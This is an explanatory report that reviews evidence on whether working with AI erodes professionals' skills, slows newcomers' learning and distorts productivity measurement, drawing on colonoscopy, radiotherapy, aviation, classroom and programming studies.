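Even a trial with perfect attendance can mislead if AI has already changed the people in the comparison group. Tommaso Bondi and Gentry Johnson study this problem in *Skill Atrophy and AI Productivity Measurement* (2026). According to a summary by Aouad and colleagues, they argue that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity when users' skills decline or when one person's learning affects another's. They also examine how estimates can differ between randomised trials and panel data, which follow the same people over time.

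The illustrative worker whose impatient manager plans two years ahead loses skill, and in the long run produces 90% of their original output with AI and 69% without it. If a researcher then switches off the AI on randomly chosen days, this properly randomised trial will show that AI raises output by 31%, even though the worker produces about 10% less than if they had never used AI. The trial correctly measures what would happen if the firm took the AI away tomorrow, but a manager could easily mistake the result for the benefit of having adopted AI in the first place.

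In a trial that compares workers' days with and without AI, more deskilling makes the AI look better because workers do worse on the days without it. Panel data have the same flaw if the analyst compares a worker's days with and without AI after adoption. Comparing workers with their own records from before adoption avoids this flaw, but the result then also reflects anything else that has changed since, such as easier cases or a better AI model.

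Because colleagues learn from one another, AI use can distort a trial's comparison even if the people without AI never use it. Someone who lets the AI solve the hard cases may have less to teach their colleagues. Suppose AI users produce 110 units, and their colleagues without AI drop from 100 to 95 because they pick up fewer tips. The trial would show a gain of 16%, but the gain over an office with no AI would be 10%.

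Both biases can also hide benefits. If the AI teaches its users, as it may have done in *Generative AI at Work*, their unaided performance improves and an on-off comparison understates the benefit. AI users might also pass on what they learn to colleagues without AI, which would narrow the measured gap.

Trials usually assume that the result for one person or task doesn't depend on whether others get the treatment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objected that this assumption fails in METR's first experiment. Each developer did both treated and untreated tasks, so working on one could affect the next. In the second experiment, some developers worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

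These biases take time to build up. Workers' skills can't have changed much during Alibaba's four-week trial, so its estimate of the immediate effect is probably sound, but it contains almost no information about deskilling. A study that runs for years could detect deskilling but is more exposed to contamination. Singh and colleagues suggest repeatedly measuring workers' skill on tasks kept free of AI, which would show whether a growing gap comes from improvements in the tool or a decline in workers' skill.

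### Costs in someone else's budget

Measuring over a longer period doesn't help if gains and harm are recorded separately and nobody combines them. Suppose that in the invented ledger one team does the work and another repairs it. The first team reports a 20% gain every year. The second team's workload eventually triples, and its manager has to explain why it is falling behind. No single dashboard shows that the firm as a whole is losing.

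The work of checking AI output is easily shifted to someone else. Whoever generates a report with AI counts the time saved, while the hours spent checking it are recorded under a colleague's name. Maintenance work can also shift. Some developers in METR's second experiment said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI. METR doesn't report the direction of the difference, and the experiment timed the developers without measuring the effect on whoever has to change the code next.

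Harm from lost training can appear furthest from the decision that caused it. Brookings points out that writing the memo unaided looks like a needless slog to the firm, the supervisor and even the junior analyst. Skipping it saves time this quarter, but the harm appears later, when the firm needs a senior analyst who can tell that a plausible memo is wrong. By then the supervisor may have been promoted because of the time saved, and the analyst may work for a competitor.

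Benefits can also cross team boundaries. If an insurer's claims handlers use AI to write clearer letters, the complaints department gets fewer calls, but the handlers get no credit. Leaving out other teams could therefore bias the result in either direction. But the team that bought the AI has to justify the expense, so it has much more reason to look for benefits elsewhere in the firm than for costs.

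## Do experienced professionals lose skill after working with AI?

Few researchers have measured how well experienced professionals perform unaided before and after they start working with AI. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. In Poland, doctors' unaided performance dropped sharply within about three months of the AI's introduction. Studies in Norway and Japan found no clear drop.

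### A fall in four Polish clinics

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer, usually over many years. A doctor who finds one during a colonoscopy can prevent the cancer by removing it. Nobody knows at the time what a doctor has missed, and the patient may not find out for years, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If two doctors see similar patients and one has a much lower rate, that doctor is probably missing more. Higher rates are associated with fewer bowel cancers and deaths after colonoscopy, probably because they reflect more careful inspection, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in a medical journal.

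Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps, including adenomas, on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

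The researchers compared 795 procedures from the three months or so before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (detections divided by non-detections) were 0.69 times what they had been before, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. That interval excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no change, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

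An output metric would not have revealed any loss of skill. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose by 74% between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its national bowel screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when they used the AI. A manager who compared colonoscopies with and without AI after its introduction would have seen a benefit of about 3 percentage points, even though both detection rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar drop in unaided detection may have inflated the average gain of about 8 points in randomised trials of these systems. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided procedures in each trial had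 used AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived, and the two groups differed. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, but it also included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

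The detection rate with AI makes it more plausible that the patients had changed. If the patients had been comparable and the AI had helped as much as it did in the randomised trials, the rate should have been around 30%, even after the fall in unaided performance. It was 25.3%, below the original unaided rate, although that difference could be due to chance. This AI may have helped less than usual, but if the patients who came off the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, that would explain the lower rates both with and without AI.

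Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested another cause in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. But the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. The suspension of screening had freed up time for these procedures, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, which weakens the objection.

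The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's drop could easily be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. This difference is more likely to reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, than a greater effect of AI on women's skills, for which there is no obvious reason. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the larger falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

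Critics also point out that two secondary outcomes did not fall significantly: the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. This fall was not statistically significant because the count varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half. These results leave open whether the doctors missed anything dangerous, and they don't count strongly against a loss of skill.

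The speed of the fall in detection is a better reason for doubt. The doctors still practised without AI in 47% of the procedures analysed after its introduction. In Caosun and Aral's model, someone who used AI for the other 53% would lose about 4% of their skill in three months at the illustrative forgetting rate of 0.3 a year, but detection fell by 21%. If the detection rate is a fair measure of skill, the doctors would have had to forget at a rate of at least 2 a year, which seems very fast for people with decades of experience.

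A change in attention could happen much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But people in both experiments had or expected AI help, whereas the Polish doctors could see that theirs was off.

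van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. This could be a sensible division of labour as long as the AI is on, but it becomes unsafe if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong.

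An employer should care which explanation is right. A doctor who has stopped looking as hard might recover after a reminder, while one who has lost the ability to recognise a flat, pale adenoma would need to practise again.

### A Norwegian trial with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

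Six of the doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after the researchers removed the AI. Three of the six did worse afterwards than before, and the other three did better. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant loss either.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors |
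|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | Any type of polyp of at least 5 mm |
| AI use during the "after" period | Still on during other days | None |
| Detection rate without AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

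The Norwegian odds ratio isn't adjusted for differences between patients, but the Polish one was almost the same before adjustment, at 0.70.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss. An odds ratio of 0.76, at the bottom of the interval, would mean detection had dropped from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as in Poland. A rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true loss of 3 percentage points.

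The two studies' intervals also overlap at odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89, so both results are compatible with a true loss of roughly 2 to 5 points. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the estimates about 7% of the time.

But the studies may have measured different effects. The Norwegian clinics counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, and the doctors judged the size by eye. If AI mainly makes doctors less alert to tiny growths, the Polish measure could detect the change while the Norwegian one missed it. Such a loss would also matter less to patients, since few tiny growths become dangerous. The Norwegian count did include serrated lesions, though, which can also lead to cancer and which the Polish rate mostly left out.

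The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harmful effect may wear off once the AI is gone. This would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. But doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI would still be less prepared if the system failed.

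The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, compared with about 40 per doctor in the Polish analysis. If lack of unaided practice caused the loss of skill, the Norwegians should have lost more than the Polish doctors. But the AI didn't measurably improve the Norwegians' detection, and some doctors found its alerts distracting. They may have mostly ignored the AI, in which case using it was unlikely to reduce their skill.

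Neither study followed a similar group of doctors who never used AI. In Norway, all the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, and the experienced doctors' final phase came on average almost ten months after their first. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a small loss of skill.

A longer Japanese study also found no decline, and its doctors, like the Polish ones, alternated between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed from 2021 to 2023 at one hospital, which had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

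This is some of the best evidence against a rapid and lasting decline, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A doctor who improved by 2 points but would have improved by 5 without AI would not appear to have lost any skill. The letter on AI-supported polyp detection raises another concern about the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, although the hospital didn't assign patients to rooms at random. This is possibly because the system drew doctors' attention to trivial growths, which would be a harm that occurs while they use AI rather than a lasting loss of skill.

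### What clinicians notice in themselves

Ehsan and colleagues looked more closely at how a loss of skill might develop day to day, which detection rates can't show, in the radiation oncology service where clinicians said their intuition was "rusting". They spent a year with 42 people at a North American hospital system, including 15 cancer doctors, 12 medical physicists and 7 dosimetrists, who design radiation treatments. The AI drafted treatment plans for staff to review and adjust.

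The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, in which clinicians described their thoughts as they worked. The AI succeeded by conventional measures, as planning was faster, the plans were slightly better and staff felt more confident. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

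Think-aloud sessions are good evidence of how people work. They can show that someone considers fewer alternatives or approves a plan more quickly, which a count of finished plans would miss, but not whether this is a mistake. If the AI's first plan is good, making three more may waste time, and the researchers saw no errors from the shortcut.

Interviews are weaker evidence of lost skill because clinicians may misjudge themselves, as the programmers in METR's first experiment did. Some might feel rusty only because unaided work now seems slow by comparison, while others might be losing skill without noticing. The worry is common in any case. Lenharo reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

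The closest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. They finished, but took longer than they used to. The exercise had too few participants and no formal measurement, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The researchers also changed the system during the year by adding a display of colleagues' past decisions and reasons, partly to discourage staff from relying too heavily on the AI. The study is useful mainly for suggesting how deskilling might begin and which early warning signs an employer could track.

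Some clinicians took their own precautions. One made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice. Another organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Nobody tested whether these habits worked, but the bet is an easy way to make people think before they see the AI's answer.

### Hand skills and reasoning in the cockpit

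Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so studies of them can show longer-term effects than any study of medical AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised.

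The pilots had more trouble with the reasoning that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established model of how automation affects skill, in which motor skills largely survive but judgment declines.

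The division is imperfect. In a published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors cite a 2016 aviation study as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. Both findings could be right, since a pilot can lose some precision but remain competent at the controls. Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they couldn't measure how much any pilot's skills had declined.

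Still, the distinction helps show what a test of unaided performance should include. Someone who takes over from a failed system has to notice the failure, work out what is wrong and decide what to do before their manual skill can help. The crew of Air France flight 447 faced this problem in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. A company that checks only whether staff can complete a routine task by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that they are ready to take over.

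Colonoscopy also combines the two kinds of skill. Doctors steer the camera by hand and recognise growths by eye, and the AI used in Poland helped only with recognition. In procedures done without AI, the doctors reached the far end of the bowel about 99% of the time, both before and after the AI was introduced. This suggests that any decline was in recognising growths rather than in steering. It doesn't test whether steering would fade without practice, because the doctors never stopped doing it.

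Radiation planning depends even more on judgment. One senior cancer doctor told Ehsan and colleagues that he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but that this now happened less often. If he is right, a test using standard cases might miss the loss.

### How firm is the finding?

There is very little evidence from outside colonoscopy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases up to August 2026 for a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the nine studies he appraised in detail, only the Polish one found evidence of lost unaided skill. His review wasn't exhaustive, and the nine studies don't include the Norwegian trial, but radiology and pathology still seem to lack a comparable before-and-after study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling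 in ultrasound.

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a randomised trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, has a more promising design. Junior and expert patent lawyers draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, then repeat the tasks three months later. Independent raters score the work without knowing how it was produced. Testing both tasks could show whether lawyers lose the ability to write, to spot faults, or neither, but three months is probably too short to reveal a slow decline.

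Budzyń and his co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. It is reasonable evidence that unaided detection fell in four clinics, but weak evidence that AI caused the fall, and even weaker evidence that the doctors had lost skill rather than become less attentive. Sánchez similarly concludes that the available studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

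The evidence for a slow loss of skill over many years comes more from older automation, including the pilots and the accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade with their software. The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that AI is unlikely to cause a large, rapid and permanent loss, at least in colonoscopy, but they don't rule out a small one. No study has yet tracked experienced professionals' unaided performance over five or ten years of AI use.

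## Do newcomers who work with AI still learn the job?

People who let AI solve problems for them usually learn less from those problems, at least over the hour or so that most experiments last. But some new customer support workers seem to have learned from their AI assistant. Nobody has yet followed newcomers for years. Someone who starts a job with AI may never acquire a skill that earlier recruits picked up by doing the work themselves. Ke and colleagues, writing about medical education in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, call this "never-skilling".

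### A loss with no earlier score

The Polish clinics could detect a drop in unaided performance because their doctors had worked for years without AI. A newcomer has no earlier score to compare with, and repeated testing doesn't solve the problem, because beginners nearly always improve. Suppose a trainee claims handler settles 30% of claims correctly without AI in the first month and 60% after two years. The trainee has learned something, but the employer can't tell whether two years of unaided work would have taken the same person to 60% or to 85%. To find out, the employer would need to compare the trainee with recruits who trained without AI, and there may soon be no such recruits.

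A trainee's finished work looks much the same whether they understood it or relied on the AI. Output gains also tend to be largest for newcomers. In *Generative AI at Work*, support workers in their first month gained most from the assistant, while those with more than a year's experience resolved no more issues per hour than before. Workers who had the assistant from the day they joined resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that colleagues without it took eight to ten months to reach. Workers who merely followed the AI's suggestions could have produced the same figures, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond avoid the term "learning curve" here. A manager could easily mistake these figures for evidence of fast learning.

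### What people learn while AI helps

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others had an open chatbot based on the AI model GPT-4, and a third group had a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor used solutions supplied by teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

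On the practice problems, pupils without AI scored 28%, those with the open chatbot about 42% (48% higher), and those with the guided tutor about 65% (127% higher). All pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised without AI scored 32%, those who had used the open chatbot scored about 27% (17% lower), and those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores without measurably improving exam scores, so anyone judging either tool by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much pupils learned.

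*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, considers whether the chatbot's mistakes caused the harm. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked directly for an answer. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem, by far the most common kind, had little effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve the problem. Pupils with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

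In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults for three online experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In each experiment, one group worked with an AI for roughly ten minutes, then lost access to it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The researchers had given the AI the correct solution to every problem, so wrong answers can't explain the results.

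In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74%. Much of this gap may come from a design flaw. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed about a quarter of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI, who could get through the practice by copying answers. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap was smaller, with 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the others. In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%.

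People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. In the first experiment, the skip rate was 20% for people who had used AI and 11% for those who had not. In the third, the rates were 8% and 1%. In the second and largest experiment, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems after using it.

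Neither result shows that these adults failed to learn fractions, which most of them already knew. Those who had worked alone had just practised a dozen problems, so they may simply have been warmed up. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working by hand feels more laborious afterwards. This effect could make learning harder if it lasted, but it might wear off within hours.

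In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

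The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill most needed to check an AI's work. Programmers with AI had less practice at this because they typically ran into one error during the tasks, while those without it ran into three. But more than half of the 52 programmers had at least seven years' experience, so they were new to the library rather than to programming. Someone new to both might lose more by relying on AI, or might be too lost to learn much without it.

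Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the AI. Four programmers delegated everything to it, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the AI write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people who ask questions may be better learners anyway. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among more people. In their second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the earlier test, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation, but they might still have differed in motivation.

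### When the assistant crashed

The best evidence that newcomers can learn from AI at work comes from outages of the customer support assistant studied in *Generative AI at Work*. The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, and workers had to answer customers without it. If they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have gone back to their old speed.

Workers who lost the assistant in an outage one month after getting it were not much faster than before they had it. Those who lost it after three months finished their chats noticeably sooner than before they had it. Only workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Those who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, even after months of access. Both groups were gaining experience, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

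These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. The outages also didn't happen at random, so the affected chats may have been unusually simple. The researchers could measure how long each of these chats took, but not whether the worker solved the problem. They also had little data beyond five months after adoption. The result is reasonable evidence that some workers learned to do part of their job faster, but it doesn't show that they became experts.

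### Why copying helped some people and not others

The support workers who followed the AI most closely learned the most, while the programmers who delegated everything learned little. The type of help may explain the difference. A pupil who asks a chatbot for 5/6 − 1/3 and gets 1/2 isn't shown how to subtract fractions. But a suggested reply to a customer, such as a question that narrows down the fault, is an example of the skill, and the worker can reuse it in the next chat.

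Explanations written by AI can teach, too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, learners who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. Hints written by human tutors produced gains that weren't significantly different from ChatGPT's.

Motivation may also affect how much people learn. The Turkish pupils' practice scores counted towards their grades, so copying an answer could raise their grades immediately. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible. A support worker has more reason to remember how to fix a payroll problem, because another customer will probably have the same one soon.

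Support workers also got quick feedback, since they could see how each customer reacted to a suggestion. Before they had the AI, their training consisted of brief weekly coaching sessions, in which managers could review only a few of their conversations. The assistant therefore added guidance they had lacked, whereas the open chatbot at the Turkish school mostly replaced pupils' own practice.

Of these explanations, only the type of help has direct experimental support, from the comparison between the open chatbot and the guided tutor. None of the experiments varied people's motivation or feedback. If the type of help matters most, AI agents could be worse for learning than assistants, because they need less involvement from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect this, but they tested only a chat assistant.

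Some developers disagree. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI. About 37% of their answers concerned work that had been beyond them. However, the survey asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, which invites favourable answers. It also couldn't show how much of the new work they could do without AI.

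### Minutes, months and years

All of these results come from early in people's use of AI, and most of them come from the same hour.

| Study | Time with AI | When people worked unaided | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Four class sessions | Later in the same 90-minute session | 17% lower than without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Four class sessions | Later in the same 90-minute session | No clear difference |
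| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Immediately afterwards | 6 to 17 percentage points lower than without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately afterwards | About 15 percentage points lower than without AI |
| *Generative AI at Work* | Several months | During outages | Faster than before adoption, after about three months |

A gap measured within the hour might close after a day of ordinary practice or widen each time someone relies on AI again. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework, so the effect can probably outlast a single session. But becoming a competent lawyer or engineer takes years, and none of these studies shows that AI leaves people less skilled at the end of that time. The support workers' gains haven't been shown to last for years either. Ni and colleagues,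 who ran the trial at Alibaba, leave long-run learning to future research.

### From fewer juniors to fewer reviewers

Recruits who learn too little may later be poor at reviewing other people's work, and graduates who never get hired won't become reviewers at all.

Suppose a firm has 80 senior reviewers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and training a junior to replace one takes six years. The firm normally promotes eight people a year, which keeps the number of reviewers steady. If it halves its intake of juniors, it saves their salaries immediately and can still promote eight people a year for six years. In the seventh year it can promote only four, and the number of reviewers falls to 76, then to about 72 in the eighth. Even if the firm restores its old intake in the ninth year, those recruits won't be ready until the fifteenth, and by then only about 57 reviewers will be left.

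A firm could promote people sooner or hire reviewers from competitors, but competitors can't all solve a shortage by hiring from one another. The firm might also need fewer than 80 reviewers if AI takes over some of the checking. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a related model by the economist Enrique Ide. In it, automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices normally pick up unwritten know-how by working with experts.

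There is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. In occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

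In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported similar signs in France in October 2026. Permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, but total employment did not differ between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. A company that tracked only its headcount could therefore miss a change in who was joining.

AI may not be the main cause. Interest rates rose and remote work spread over roughly the same period, though the American gap remains after adjusting for both and after excluding technology firms. Adjusting for education shrinks the gap, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* therefore presents its findings as early warning signs rather than estimates of what AI caused. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which updates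 the payroll figures, also cites a study using data up to 2024 that linked AI exposure to rising employment across whole sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed but won't be reviewing code in 2034. There is fairly good evidence that fewer young people are entering exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. A resulting shortage of senior staff is still a prediction, since most people hired as juniors before 2022 are only now becoming senior.

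### Knowledge that everyone shares

When a programmer works out why a program crashes and posts the answer online, other programmers can use it. If an AI agent fixes the crash, the programmer saves an afternoon, but there may be nothing to post. Acemoglu and his co-authors model what could happen if many people stop learning this way.

In their model, a good decision needs both general and specific knowledge. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work in general, as well as their own plans and tolerance for risk. Studying provides both kinds, and a little of what each person learns adds to the shared general knowledge. People ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to study.

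An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice gives people less reason to study. They make better decisions at first but add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. People need general knowledge to make sense of their own circumstances, so as the stock shrinks, studying becomes less useful and they study even less. If people's effort to learn responds strongly enough to the AI and its advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "knowledge collapse".

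A moderately accurate AI can therefore be better for people in the long run than a very accurate one. Aouad and colleagues found that a middling tool could be the worst choice, but they modelled workers' own skills rather than knowledge that people share. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making AI advice less precise to keep people learning. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

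There is some evidence for the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to generative AI. The decline shows that programmers are sharing fewer answers in public, but not that they know less. *Generative AI at Work* offers a smaller example, an AI assistant for support workers that learned from the best workers' conversations. Those workers gained no speed from it, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. If the best workers start copying the AI, it will have fewer good new answers to learn from, although the assistant's quality didn't decline during the study.

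The prediction of complete collapse is much more doubtful. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know to younger ones. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with a version of the model in which AI produces some general knowledge. That knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero, but this result depends on AI being an imperfect substitute for human learning. The collapse also depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI advice improves, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured this.

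## Do hidden faults build up in software written with AI?

Projects that adopt AI coding tools seem to end up with more complicated code and more warnings from automatic code checkers. Much of the increase comes from having more code, and it isn't clear that AI makes each line worse than a person would. In one controlled experiment, developers took no longer to extend AI-assisted code than code written without AI. Nobody has yet followed AI-written software long enough to count failures that take years to appear.

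### How a shortcut becomes a debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan. Releasing imperfect code gets a product out sooner, which can be worthwhile if the team soon fixes the code. Until then, its flaws slightly slow everyone who works on it, and Cunningham called this lost time interest. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) extends the comparison. The principal is the work needed to fix the code, and the interest is the extra effort of maintaining it until then.

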